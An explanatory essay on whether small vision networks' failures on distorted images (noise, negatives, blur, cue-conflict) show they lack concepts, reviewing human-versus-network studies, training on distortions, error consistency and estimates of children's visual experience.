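# Out-of-distribution generalisation in small vision networks and in human vision, and what it shows about concepts and understanding

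## The argument and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a learning system's ability to give right answers on data that differ statistically from its training data. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on clean colour photographs. It sorted new photographs into sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, more accurately than people did. When they added a kind of random pixel noise that was absent from the training data, the network's accuracy fell close to chance, about 6 per cent for sixteen categories, while people did far better.

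Some researchers draw a conclusion about minds from failures like this one. They reason that a system that can label clean pictures of dogs but not a grainy one never had the concept of a dog. In their view, it had a trick that worked on one sort of picture, and it does not understand what it labels. Reaching that conclusion from a drop in accuracy takes several separate claims. Some are about networks, one is about human eyesight, and the one the argument depends on most is about what concepts are.

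### The argument in six premises

1. Networks optimised on one distribution of images fail on images from outside it.
2. People do not fail on such images.
3. The failure shows that the network lacks something. It does not merely show that something hindered the network in using what it has.
4. What the network lacks is the concept of the thing pictured, since having a concept requires this kind of generalisation.
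5. So the network lacks concepts.
6. So it lacks general understanding.

Strictly speaking 5 and 6 are conclusions, but it is convenient to number them with the rest.

The argument fails without premise 2. With enough noise, nobody can recognise a dog in an image, and a network's failure on such an image is not evidence that it lacks the concept. Human success shows that the image still contains the information needed to recognise the object. It also matters because of premise 4. If having a concept requires this kind of generalisation, and people turned out to fail on comparable images, the argument would imply that they lack the concepts too.

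Premise 3 depends on the distinction between performance, which is what a system does on a given test, and competence, which is what it knows or is able to do. Someone who cannot name a friend across a dark car park still knows the friend. Anyone who accepts premise 3 rules out the possibility that the network likewise has the competence but fails to show it, and needs to give a reason for ruling this out.

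The later steps also have gaps. Failing on grainy images of dogs could at most show that a network lacks the concept of a dog. Step 5 is about concepts in general, so it follows only if the failures occur across many categories. Step 6 follows from step 5 only if general understanding requires concepts, which is plausible but is a further claim.

### Who argues this way

The six-step version is a reconstruction. Its parts come from different people, most of whom commit to only some of the steps.

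Yan and Zhou (2017) come closest to stating the whole argument, in *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?* They asked whether a network could learn simple visual ideas, such as left-right symmetry, from examples. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained it further on computer-drawn shapes, some symmetrical and some not. Then they edited these shapes just enough to reverse the right answer, by erasing a piece from one side of a symmetrical figure or mirroring one half of a lopsided one. A network that had grasped symmetry would find the edited shapes easy, but one that had memorised the training shapes would get them wrong. Yan and Zhou added the edited shapes to the training set, made harder edits and repeated the process. Finally, they tested the networks on triangles, squares and balls in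 arrangements unlike anything in training.

People often learned the task from very few examples and then made only careless mistakes, even on the unfamiliar arrangements. The networks needed about ten thousand times as many examples and still made obvious errors, which Yan and Zhou took to signal "a lack of true 'understanding'". That inference goes directly from premises 1 and 2 to something like 6. Their results are mixed, which fits poorly with an all-or-nothing verdict about understanding. The networks learned to count up to three objects more easily than they learned symmetry, and in some rounds a network scored near 100 per cent on patterns absent from its training.

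*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains an early version of premises 3 to 5. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Such alterations caused errors in networks that performed excellently on ordinary test images, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were "not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared the networks to a Potemkin village because they worked well only on naturally occurring images.

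Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, makes most of the argument that leads from 3 to 6. She argues that networks learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answer on the training set for the wrong reasons, instead of the concepts their makers wanted to teach. She thinks their unhuman errors make it clear that they do not understand their data, "at least not in the human sense", but she leaves open whether more layers and more data would change that. The qualification matters because a system that does not understand in the human sense might still understand in another sense.

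A second paper, Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), explains in the opposite direction, starting from what AI systems lack. A vision system can label a photograph of the Golden Gate "a bridge", but it lacks the knowledge that lets people recognise bridges in all sorts of settings and speak of the bridge of a nose or of a song. Mitchell holds this lack at least partly responsible for the brittleness of AI systems. That allows for other causes, but premises 3 and 4 depend on them being minor.

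The most explicit inference from failure to a missing concept is in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), which discusses Breakout, a video game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks. A widely circulated video credited a game-playing network with realising that the best tactic is to tunnel through the wall. A more efficient successor to that network failed when other researchers raised the paddle slightly or put a new wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that it is misleading to credit such systems with a concept of wall or paddle, and he likened the mistake to the overattributions that psychologists warn against when they study animals. His argument applies premises 3 to 5 to these two concepts. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues similarly for something nearer to 6. It takes the failures of self-driving cars just beyond the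 edge of their expertise to show that they have no common sense to fall back on.

The best support for premise 4 comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). Lake and colleagues argue that people who learn a new handwritten character learn a concept, meaning a model of the class that they can apply flexibly in new ways. From a single example, a person can recognise other instances, draw new ones and break the character into its strokes. But their main criticism of networks is that they need too many examples and learn too little from them, and they say little about noise. They also don't conclude that networks cannot have concepts, since they expect future networks to gain causal reasoning and many other abilities. They report a reviewer's objection that people bring years of related experience to each new task while the network starts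 from scratch, and they agree with it. Anyone who relies on premise 2 must answer the same objection.

Other writers are more doubtful. Madan's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contrasts struggling models with people who adapt effortlessly, then immediately asks whether people really do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises a difficulty for premise 3 in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He says that some of the strange errors may come from features that really predict the label but that people cannot perceive. Such an error would show that the network has an ability people lack. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) rejects the assumption that networks learn the same concepts as humans, because shortcuts are enough for simple classification. This claim is weaker than 5, since a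 network whose categories differ from ours might still have concepts of its own.

### How a convolutional network works

Most of the evidence for premise 1 concerns convolutional networks. Such a network receives a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A filter is a smaller grid of adjustable numbers called weights, say 3 by 3. The network places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each brightness by the weight on top of it, adds the nine products and a tenth adjustable number, the bias, and stores the result. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the image.

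A filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, with a bias of 0. On an evenly lit patch, the products cancel and the result is 0. On a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the result is 3. The grid of results therefore shows where the image changes from dark to bright, going from left to right. Training, rather than a person, sets these weights.

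Each filter has nine weights and one bias, so a layer of 16 filters has 160 parameters, whatever the size of the image. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the layer produces 16 maps of 26 by 26 results. If each of those 10,816 results had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need about 8.5 million parameters. Sharing each filter across the image also builds in one sort of generalisation. As Marcus explains, the network can treat a circle in the top left as the same thing as a circle in the bottom right without having been trained on both.

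Each further layer takes the previous layer's maps as its input. Between layers, the network typically sets negative results to zero and keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width of each map. Each of the 32 filters in the second layer covers all 16 maps, so it has 9 × 16 weights and a bias, which gives the layer 4,640 parameters. Later filters can respond to combinations of edges, and then to combinations of those. The final layers are ordinary ones, in which every unit has a weight for every input, and they produce a probability for each category. In the digit reader, they have 64 units and then ten outputs, one for each digit, which brings the network's total to 56,714 parameters.

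### What training minimises

The network's weights start out random, so its first answers are random too. Training compares the network's answer for an image with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the answer was. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, which is about 0.01 if that probability was 99 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and training then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

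The training distribution, P, is the statistical population of images from which the training examples come. Training aims to minimise the average loss over it,

L(P) = E[ ℓ( f(x), y ) ], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where f(x) is the network's answer to image x, y is the correct label, ℓ is the loss and E stands for the average. In practice engineers average over the training images they have. An in-distribution test then measures the network on new images from P. An out-of-distribution test draws its images from another distribution, Q, whose statistics differ while the right answer stays the same in kind.

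In the usual case, which statisticians call covariate shift, the images change but the boundary between the classes does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The surveys also list "concept shift", which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a change in the relation between features and labels. The word "concept" in this term refers to a labelling rule and is unrelated to premise 4.

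A low loss on P does not guarantee a low loss on Q. Suppose that the images in Q never occur under P, and that a network f classifies both sets correctly. Another network g could agree with f on every image P can produce and be wrong on all others. The two would have the same L(P), so minimising L(P) does not favour f over g. If the images in Q are merely rare under P, there is a weak guarantee: when no image is more than M times as probable under Q as under P, L(Q) is at most M times L(P). For example, if one training image in a thousand is a night scene, a network that gets every night scene wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1 per cent on P, but 100 per cent on a Q made up of night scenes.

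Marcus illustrates the problem with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks (without convolution) to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks correctly reproduced some even numbers they had not seen but failed on odd ones, answering 14, for example, when given 15. Marcus concludes in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that such a network has not learned the identity relation. But every even number ends in 0 in binary, so "copy the number" and "copy all the digits but the last, and write 0" agree on every training example, and the second rule gives 14 for 15. The network therefore found a rule that fits all its training data, and people's preference for the first rule does not come from the training examples.

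So something besides the training loss must determine what a network does on Q. It may be the network's design, as when convolution determines how it handles position, or the way engineers train it. Although Goodfellow and colleagues compare trained networks to a Potemkin village, they also point out that standard training does not require a network to resist altered images, and that a deep network can at least represent a function that does. Even if a network fails on Q, another with the same design might succeed there after different training.

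### What counts as small

A digit reader like the one described above has tens of thousands of parameters. It is usually trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, 6,000 for each digit. ResNet-50 is at the upper end of "small". It is a convolutional network with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters, usually trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. The network that failed on noise was a ResNet-50 with sixteen outputs instead of a thousand, which Geirhos and colleagues trained on roughly a fifth of ImageNet. Models trained on billions of images are beyond this range. Many of them are vision-language models, which learn from images together with text.

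"Small" here means small by the standards of 2026. The network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had 60 million parameters and about a million training images, and nobody considered it small at the time. The number of training images separates small networks from large ones more sharply than the number of parameters does. A model trained on a billion pictures has had nearly 800 times as many as ImageNet contains, including much of the grain, fog and bad light that an ImageNet network would first be given in a test, so it is harder to say which images still lie outside P for that model.

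A model's size does not settle whether premise 5 is true. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) examines 46 vision encoders of various designs and sizes, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. It tests whether the step from two to three shifts those numbers in the same direction for handwritten digits as for hand gestures. Nearly all the encoders had a consistent direction within one kind of image, but the directions did not always match across kinds, and several models had learned a separate direction for each. This separation was weaker in models whose directions were more consistent within each kind.

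## Networks tested on distortions they were not trained on

Testing premise 1 requires images from outside the networks' training distribution, because a low training loss does not show whether the premise is true. Much of the later work builds on the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, who gave people and networks the same kinds of distorted photographs and the same sixteen answers to choose from.

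### The laboratory task

ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds, while most people shown a German shepherd will say "dog". Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped ImageNet's labels into sixteen everyday categories: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven and truck. For each image, they added up the probabilities a network gave to the labels in each category and took the category with the highest total as its answer. People answered by clicking on one of sixteen icons.

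In each trial, a small square marked the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, the photograph appeared for 200, and a patch of random noise called a mask replaced it for another 200. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click, and was told to guess if unsure. Failing to click counted as an error, but happened in only about 2 per cent of trials. Nobody saw the same photograph twice within an experiment.

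The short glimpse and the mask are meant to make the comparison fairer to the networks. A standard convolutional network passes an image through its layers once, from first to last. The brain also has many feedback connections, which let later stages of vision influence earlier ones, given time. People can recognise objects in ordinary photographs in under 200 milliseconds, within a single fixation of the eyes, an ability vision scientists call core object recognition. The mask then limits feedback as far as a behavioural experiment can. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, add that the quick response is meant to capture what people perceive rather than what they work out.

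The task leaves out much of ordinary seeing. Participants could not move their eyes around the picture, look again or reason about an odd shape, and longer viewing might have raised their scores. They also never had to recognise an individual, such as their own cat among a dozen others. These restrictions cannot explain why people would beat a network, but if people lose, the result is weak evidence of how well they would do with unrestricted viewing.

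Most of the experiments had five or six participants, all of them students and one of them an author, so the 82,880 trials in total come from a small number of people, each tested many times. The three ready-made networks had already trained on the undistorted photographs, which came from ImageNet's training set, and this should have helped them.

People also did better than networks in a study that let them answer at their own speed, with no mask. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught 65 people online to tell apart seven kinds of monkey, ape and lemur from 15 labelled photographs of each, and adjusted three ImageNet networks to the same task with the same photographs. On natural photographs, people's median score was 85.7 per cent, against 76 to 81 per cent for the networks. On swirled or tinted photographs, people fell to 73.8 per cent and the networks to between 46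 and 52. The tint alone brought ResNet-50 down to 23.8 per cent, while people stayed at 81. Because participants had time to think, this experiment cannot show how much of their advantage was there at first glance, which the laboratory task does test.

### Twelve distortions

The three ready-made networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested them and the participants on twelve kinds of distortion, most of them at seven or eight strengths. Two affected only colour: one turned photographs grey and the other swapped each colour for its opposite at the same brightness. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the picture, removed everything except fine detail, or rotated it by quarter turns. Any image can be decomposed into waves of light and dark, and two distortions altered these waves. Phase noise shifted them at random,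 and power equalisation gave them the same average strengths in every picture. Three "eidolon" distortions scrambled the picture, each keeping a different amount of its local structure.

The twelfth distortion was uniform noise, which produced the near-chance result described earlier. Geirhos and colleagues turned the photograph grey, cut its contrast to 30 per cent, and added a separate random number between −w and w to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A larger w makes the picture grainier. At w = 0.1, people still named 75 per cent of the objects correctly. Wichmann and Geirhos report that people got around 50 to 60 per cent right at a noise level where all three networks scored essentially at chance (6.25 per cent).

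Among the other distortions, networks and people did about equally well on the two colour changes. People were slightly better with low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and much better with blur, fine detail only, rotation and the eidolons. So premise 1 is too strong if it means that a network fails on everything outside its training distribution. Greyscale may not count as outside it, since about 1 per cent of the ImageNet photographs in these categories were already grey. But the networks also coped with swapped colours, which are a clearer case because ordinary photographs do not have them.

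When the networks failed, they tended to give the same few answers. People who could not make out a picture spread their guesses fairly evenly over the sixteen categories, but ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything under strong uniform noise, and "dog" or "bird" under phase noise. The networks mostly became less confident as the pictures got worse, but with uniform noise and the eidolons all three became more confident again at some of the higher distortion strengths. A safety system that relied on a network's confidence to catch such failures would miss some of them.

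### Training on the distortions

One objection is that people have seen rain, fog and bad television reception, while the networks had trained mostly on clear photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training new sixteen-output ResNet-50 networks on distorted images from the start. They left out the eidolons, which took too long to generate, and added a second kind of noise, salt-and-pepper, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

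Networks trained on a single distortion far outperform people on that distortion. This matters for premise 3 because it shows that the noisy pictures contain enough information for this network design to use. It also rules out the simplest explanation of the earlier failures, that such a network is not powerful enough to recognise noisy pictures.

But training on one distortion helped only slightly with a few others, and it made performance on some worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise remained near chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people. The researchers had no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise, but they judged informally that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

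Training on one distortion might be too narrow, so Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight image types each. One network's training left out only uniform noise, and the other's left out only salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight types, but they scored between 11 and 14 per cent on the noise left out, compared with above 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise. The result is striking because each network had trained on the other kind of noise, yet learning to ignore black and white specks barely helped with grey ones.

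Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training on one distortion can help a network with others. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with Gaussian noise, which adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel. They left half the images in each batch clean and tuned the strength of the noise. The network improved on corruptions absent from its training, including some that are not noise. They point out that the 2018 study had used far stronger noise. The failure to transfer is therefore real for heavy distortions and the training methods of 2018, but it is not a fixed property of the network's design.

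### Digit readers

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) used LeNet-5, a small digit classifier with three convolutional layers. They trained it on MNIST, in which every digit is light on a dark background, and tested it on negatives, where each pixel of brightness x becomes 1 − x but every edge stays in the same place. Accuracy fell from 99.21 to 34.65 per cent, and the network answered 4 and 6 too often.

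Training sets are often expanded with shifted and mirrored images to help networks generalise, but doing this with the digits lowered accuracy on negatives. The network scored 99.25 per cent on ordinary digits and 12.38 per cent on negatives, barely better than guessing. Hosseini and colleagues got similar results each time they repeated the experiment. They conjecture that current training methods do not make networks generalise concepts, which is close to premise 4.

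A less dramatic explanation is that the networks learned to rely on the ink being light, which is true of every MNIST training image and so causes no mistakes in training. Hosseini and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, in which birds, for example, come in many colours, their best network's accuracy dropped from 84.0 per cent to 47.9 per cent on negatives. On traffic signs, which look much the same within each class, accuracy dropped from 98.5 per cent to 12.7 per cent.

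They also asked ten people to classify the traffic signs, without telling them that some were negatives. The participants could consult example signs, and their accuracy was 98.48 per cent on the ordinary signs and 97.31 per cent on the negatives. They did not test people on digits. People would surely pass that test, but anyone who has read both chalk on a blackboard and ink on paper has had practice with both versions, so negative digits are not outside the distribution for them as they are for LeNet-5.

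In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) extended the test to fifteen corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, splotches, rotation and a shift of the whole digit. A simple convolutional network trained on clean digits scored 99.22 per cent on clean digits and an average of 91.21 per cent on corrupted ones, which means it made about eleven times as many errors on the corrupted digits. Its accuracy varied widely between corruptions. It scored 98.26 per cent with one kind of random noise, 67.17 per cent when only the outlines of the digits remained, and 56.33 per cent when the digits had been shifted.

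The last figure is surprising because a convolutional network shares its filters across the image, which helps it handle changes in position. But the network's final layers have a separate weight for each place on the feature maps, and training on centred digits does little to make these layers treat a stroke near the edge like one in the middle.

Mu and Gilmer then repeated the leave-one-out experiment on a larger scale. From a pool of 31 corruptions, they continued the network's training on 30 and tested it on the one left out. Averaged over all 31, accuracy on the missing corruption rose only from 90.4 per cent to 91.7. Training on all 31 gave 98.0. The results for single corruptions vary more than that average suggests, as these examples show (accuracy in per cent):

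| Tested on | Trained on clean digits | Trained on all corruptions but this one | Trained on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted digits | 56.33 | 87.39 | 96.88 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 96.57 | 96.38 |
| Outlines only | 67.17 | 73.98 | 95.72 |
| Resized digits | 96.01 | 85.40 | 97.54 |
| A stripe of reversed brightness | 91.47 | 75.36 | 98.21 |

The network learned most of what it needed for shifted digits, and everything it needed for fog, from training on other corruptions. The same training made it worse on resized digits and on the stripe. These results are more mixed than those from the noisy photographs, and they fit poorly with any general claim that networks do or do not transfer what they learn. Training a network to resist one kind of altered image can also make it worse on another. One network that earlier researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples scored 10.36 per cent on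 brightened digits, where the ordinary network scored 97.32.

Mu and Gilmer chose corruptions that hurt networks and set each at a strength that exposed weaknesses, so the 91.21 per cent is not an estimate of how a digit reader copes with changes in general. They judged by eye that the digits were still readable, without testing people, and they claim only that most of the network's errors are on images that are easy for a person. The benchmark is good evidence for premise 1 but has little bearing on premise 2.

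Researchers still run such tests on new designs. *RECAP* (2026) compares a learning method loosely inspired by the brain with several standard networks, including a small ResNet. All were trained only on clean MNIST digits, then tested on fifteen types of corruption at five strengths each.

### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Accuracy says how often someone is wrong but not where. If a network and a person each miss a quarter of the images, they might be missing the same ones, for the same reasons, or have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this called error consistency, which applies a statistic known as Cohen's kappa to right and wrong answers:

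κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two observers are each 95 per cent accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of images and both wrong on 0.25 per cent, so they will agree on 90.5 per cent by chance. If they agree on 93 per cent, κ is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. Out of 1,000 images, each observer misses 50. They would share two or three of those misses if their errors were unrelated, and they share 15 when κ is 0.26. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the proportion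 of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce that much agreement.

A κ of 1 means that two observers succeed and fail on the same images, and a κ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated. The measure ignores which wrong answers they gave, so if one observer calls a dog a cat and the other calls it an oven, that counts as agreement. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to be using the same strategy.

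They compared ten people with sixteen ImageNet networks on silhouettes, line drawings and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another and count the shape as the right answer. The networks agreed with one another more than the people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of quite different construction, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. This supports premise 1 because it suggests that the failures are not accidents of one badly trained network.

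The networks' errors agreed little with people's. On the cue-conflict images, κ was 0.331 between one person and another but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S has feedback connections and was modelled on the primate visual system, but its errors were no more human. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and convolutional networks very probably use different strategies.

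The κ of 0.068 is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it looks, though the conclusion may well be right. Observers with different accuracies must disagree on some images, which limits how high κ can be. On the cue-conflict images, people averaged 77.5 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 18, so they had to disagree on at least 59.5 per cent of the images. They could agree on at most 40.5 per cent, and chance alone would give 32.4 per cent agreement, so the highest possible κ is about 0.12. The value of 0.068 is more than half of that. On the line drawings, people averaged 87 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 14, so κ could be at most about 0.05, and a value near zero is almost no evidence about strategy.

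Silhouettes are a better test, since people scored about 75 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 54 per cent, which allows a κ of up to 0.55. On silhouettes, networks that were better at ImageNet also made errors more like people's. On ordinary photographs, where people and networks both get about 96 per cent right, the networks that were better at ImageNet made errors less like people's.

Klein and colleagues raise a second problem, which is that κ is a noisy measure. Even with 400 images, its margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. They reanalysed a larger comparison from 2021, with 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, and confirmed that people agree with each other more than models agree with people, but found most of the rankings among models too uncertain to rely on. According to Wichmann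 and Geirhos, some models in that comparison with much larger training sets came close to human accuracy, yet even the best agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with each other. A gap in accuracy is therefore a less plausible explanation for these models' low agreement with people than for ResNet-50's.

The difference has since narrowed for some models, though not for small ones. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of newer vision models. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the strongest general-purpose models reach 0.54 to 0.59 on silhouettes, above the average for a pair of people. Higher accuracy does not always bring closer agreement with people. Another model in the same comparison was more accurate than people, but its successes and failures matched theirs much less closely. The measure also stops being useful for a model that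 hardly ever fails. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100 per cent, however it arrives at its answers.

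## How robust human vision is, and where it fails

Premise 2 is that people do not fail on the images that networks fail on. Comparisons so far support this for uniform noise, blur and traffic signs in negative, where people scored far better than networks trained on ordinary pictures. But researchers chose those images because they were unusual for networks, and they may be less unusual for people. If people have seen many similar images, their success is like a network's success on its own training distribution, and it is weak evidence that people generalise better than networks.

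### What "out of distribution" means for a person

Engineers can in principle list every image a network trained on, but nobody has such a list for a person. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) suggest a method that doesn't need one. They measure how far a set of images lies from ordinary photographs by how much human accuracy drops on it.

Their data come from the 2021 comparison of people with 52 models. They used 14 kinds of distortion at various strengths, which made 65 conditions with four participants each. They first converted each participant's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where most scores on clear photographs lie. Then they calculated an effect size known as Glass's delta:

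Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / (standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images)

On undistorted images the mean logit was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89 per cent, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If every participant got 75 per cent of some distorted images right, Δ would be about −3.7. It would be −7.6 at 50 per cent and −17.3 at one in sixteen, the score for guessing. Dividing by the same standard deviation each time puts blur, noise and rotation on a single scale, although their settings are in different units, such as pixels of blur and degrees of rotation.

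Xu and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to the 65 scores and those for undistorted images, and found four groups, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. The extreme group consists of the 11 conditions in which people did no better than chance, including contrast cut to 1 per cent, the strongest blur and the strongest uniform noise. Seven distortions, including line drawings and quarter turns in either direction, made no significant difference. That finding is tentative because Xu and colleagues used a strict threshold (p < 0.01) with only four participants per condition. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, the drawings and quarter turns would have made a significant difference.

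This scale measures difficulty rather than novelty. A line drawing looks very different from a photograph, but it counts as close to one because people can tell what it shows. A street in thick fog would count as far away, even for someone who walks down it in fog every winter. If an image is outside a person's distribution only when the person does badly on it, premise 2 is false by definition.

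The premise therefore has to be about images outside the network's distribution, and whether people succeed on those depends on how strong the distortion is. People fail completely in 11 of the 65 conditions, so the general claim that people do not fail on such images is wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that human accuracy varies less across kinds of distortion than model accuracy does. A weaker premise, that people still recognise objects in many distorted images on which ImageNet networks fail, fits this evidence and is enough for the argument.

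Xu and colleagues used the scale to test which models make errors most like people's. They tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision-language models and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each one using information from all the others. They used two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement. The second is how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on images they both got wrong, corrected for chance. The researchers averaged the two measures and divided the result by the agreement between people in the same condition, so a ratio of 1 would mean that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

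On the near-OOD images, convolutional networks and vision-language models matched human errors better than transformers did. On the far-OOD images, transformers matched them about as well as vision-language models did, and convolutional networks matched them least well. Under heavy blur and uniform noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Averaging over all distortion strengths would have hidden this change in ranking.

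No model approached the level of agreement between people, although several came near it on misclassification agreement when the distortion was mild. The 31 models do not include the newer general-purpose ones whose error consistency with people exceeded the human average on silhouettes. The ranking also does not isolate the effect of a network's design, because the convolutional networks were all trained on ImageNet alone, while some of the vision-language models were trained on about two billion images. Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the difference comes from training. They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional design, among the transformers.

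When a distortion is mild, people tend to misidentify the same pictures and often give the same wrong answer, as if something in the picture had misled them. As the distortion gets stronger, their errors vary more from person to person, and in the extreme group there is almost no agreement. So there may be no single human way of recognising badly degraded pictures that a model could match or fail to match.

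### Whether robustness comes from experience

Lake and colleagues accepted the objection that people bring years of experience to every new task. If human robustness comes from that experience, then a network trained on 1.3 million photographs has had too little training data, and its failure may have no deeper cause.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this idea on 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They reasoned that if robustness accumulates with experience, young children should have little of it. Each participant did one of three experiments, with salt-and-pepper noise, eidolon distortions or cue-conflict images. An image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the participant then pointed to one of sixteen pictures on a sheet, with no time limit. The children's training included role-play,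 and they could stop after any block of twenty trials.

The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on clear photographs. Much of the difference came from a few categories. The children recognised 36 per cent of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97 per cent for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on cars and aeroplanes. Huber and colleagues therefore divided each group's accuracy on distorted images by its accuracy on undistorted ones. By this measure, the youngest children were about as robust to noise as adults, and very nearly as robust to the eidolon distortions. They also beat both ImageNet-trained networks in the study. Children and adults tended to fail on the same distorted images. With salt-and-pepper noise, average error consistency was 0.36 between age groups, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

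The groups were small, with three adults in each experiment and 26 of the youngest children across the two distortion experiments. Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, so as not to discourage the children. This favours people over networks. It matters less when comparing children with adults, since it should, if anything, favour the adults.

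A five-year-old has still seen a great deal, and Huber and colleagues tried to estimate how much. They multiplied the time a child has been awake by the number of fixations per second, a fixation being a pause of the eyes on one spot. At the age of five, children have been awake for about 99 million seconds, and they make 2.56 fixations per second when they look at pictures, so they have made about 254 million fixations. Counting each one as a new image gives the highest estimate. Huber and colleagues also give lower ones, because the view often hardly changes from one fixation to the next. The table shows three of their four estimates, in millions of images:

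| Age group | Every fixation is a new image | About one image a second | About one every eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 254 | 85 | 11 |
| 7–9 | 405 | 135 | 17 |
| 10–12 | 571 | 190 | 24 |
| 13–15 | 779 | 259 | 32 |
| Adults (average age 28) | 2,024 | 675 | 84 |

For a network, the number of images seen is the size of its training set multiplied by the number of passes through it. The two networks trained on ImageNet had processed 95 million and 115 million images, about as many as a five-year-old on the middle estimate, but were 15 to 30 per cent less robust than the youngest children. SWAG, a convolutional network trained on 3.6 billion pictures from Instagram, was about as robust as the 13 to 15-year-olds. Their average accuracies on the more heavily distorted images were 64 and 66 per cent. But SWAG had processed 7.2 billion images in two passes through its training set, while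 the teenagers had seen at most about 779 million. On this count, the network needed at least nine times as much data to become as robust.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as an image. One model, BiT-M, had trained on 14 million distinct pictures and was about as robust as a child of six or seven. A child of that age has seen about as many images, at an estimated one every eight seconds. If repeated showings count, the child needed fewer images, because BiT-M went through its 14 million pictures 30 times. The lowest of the four estimates, which the table leaves out, also contains an error. Huber and colleagues describe it as one new image per minute and give 4.24 million for a five-year-old, but they got that figure by dividing the number of fixations by 60. One image per minute would be about 1.7 million, which would make children look even more efficient.

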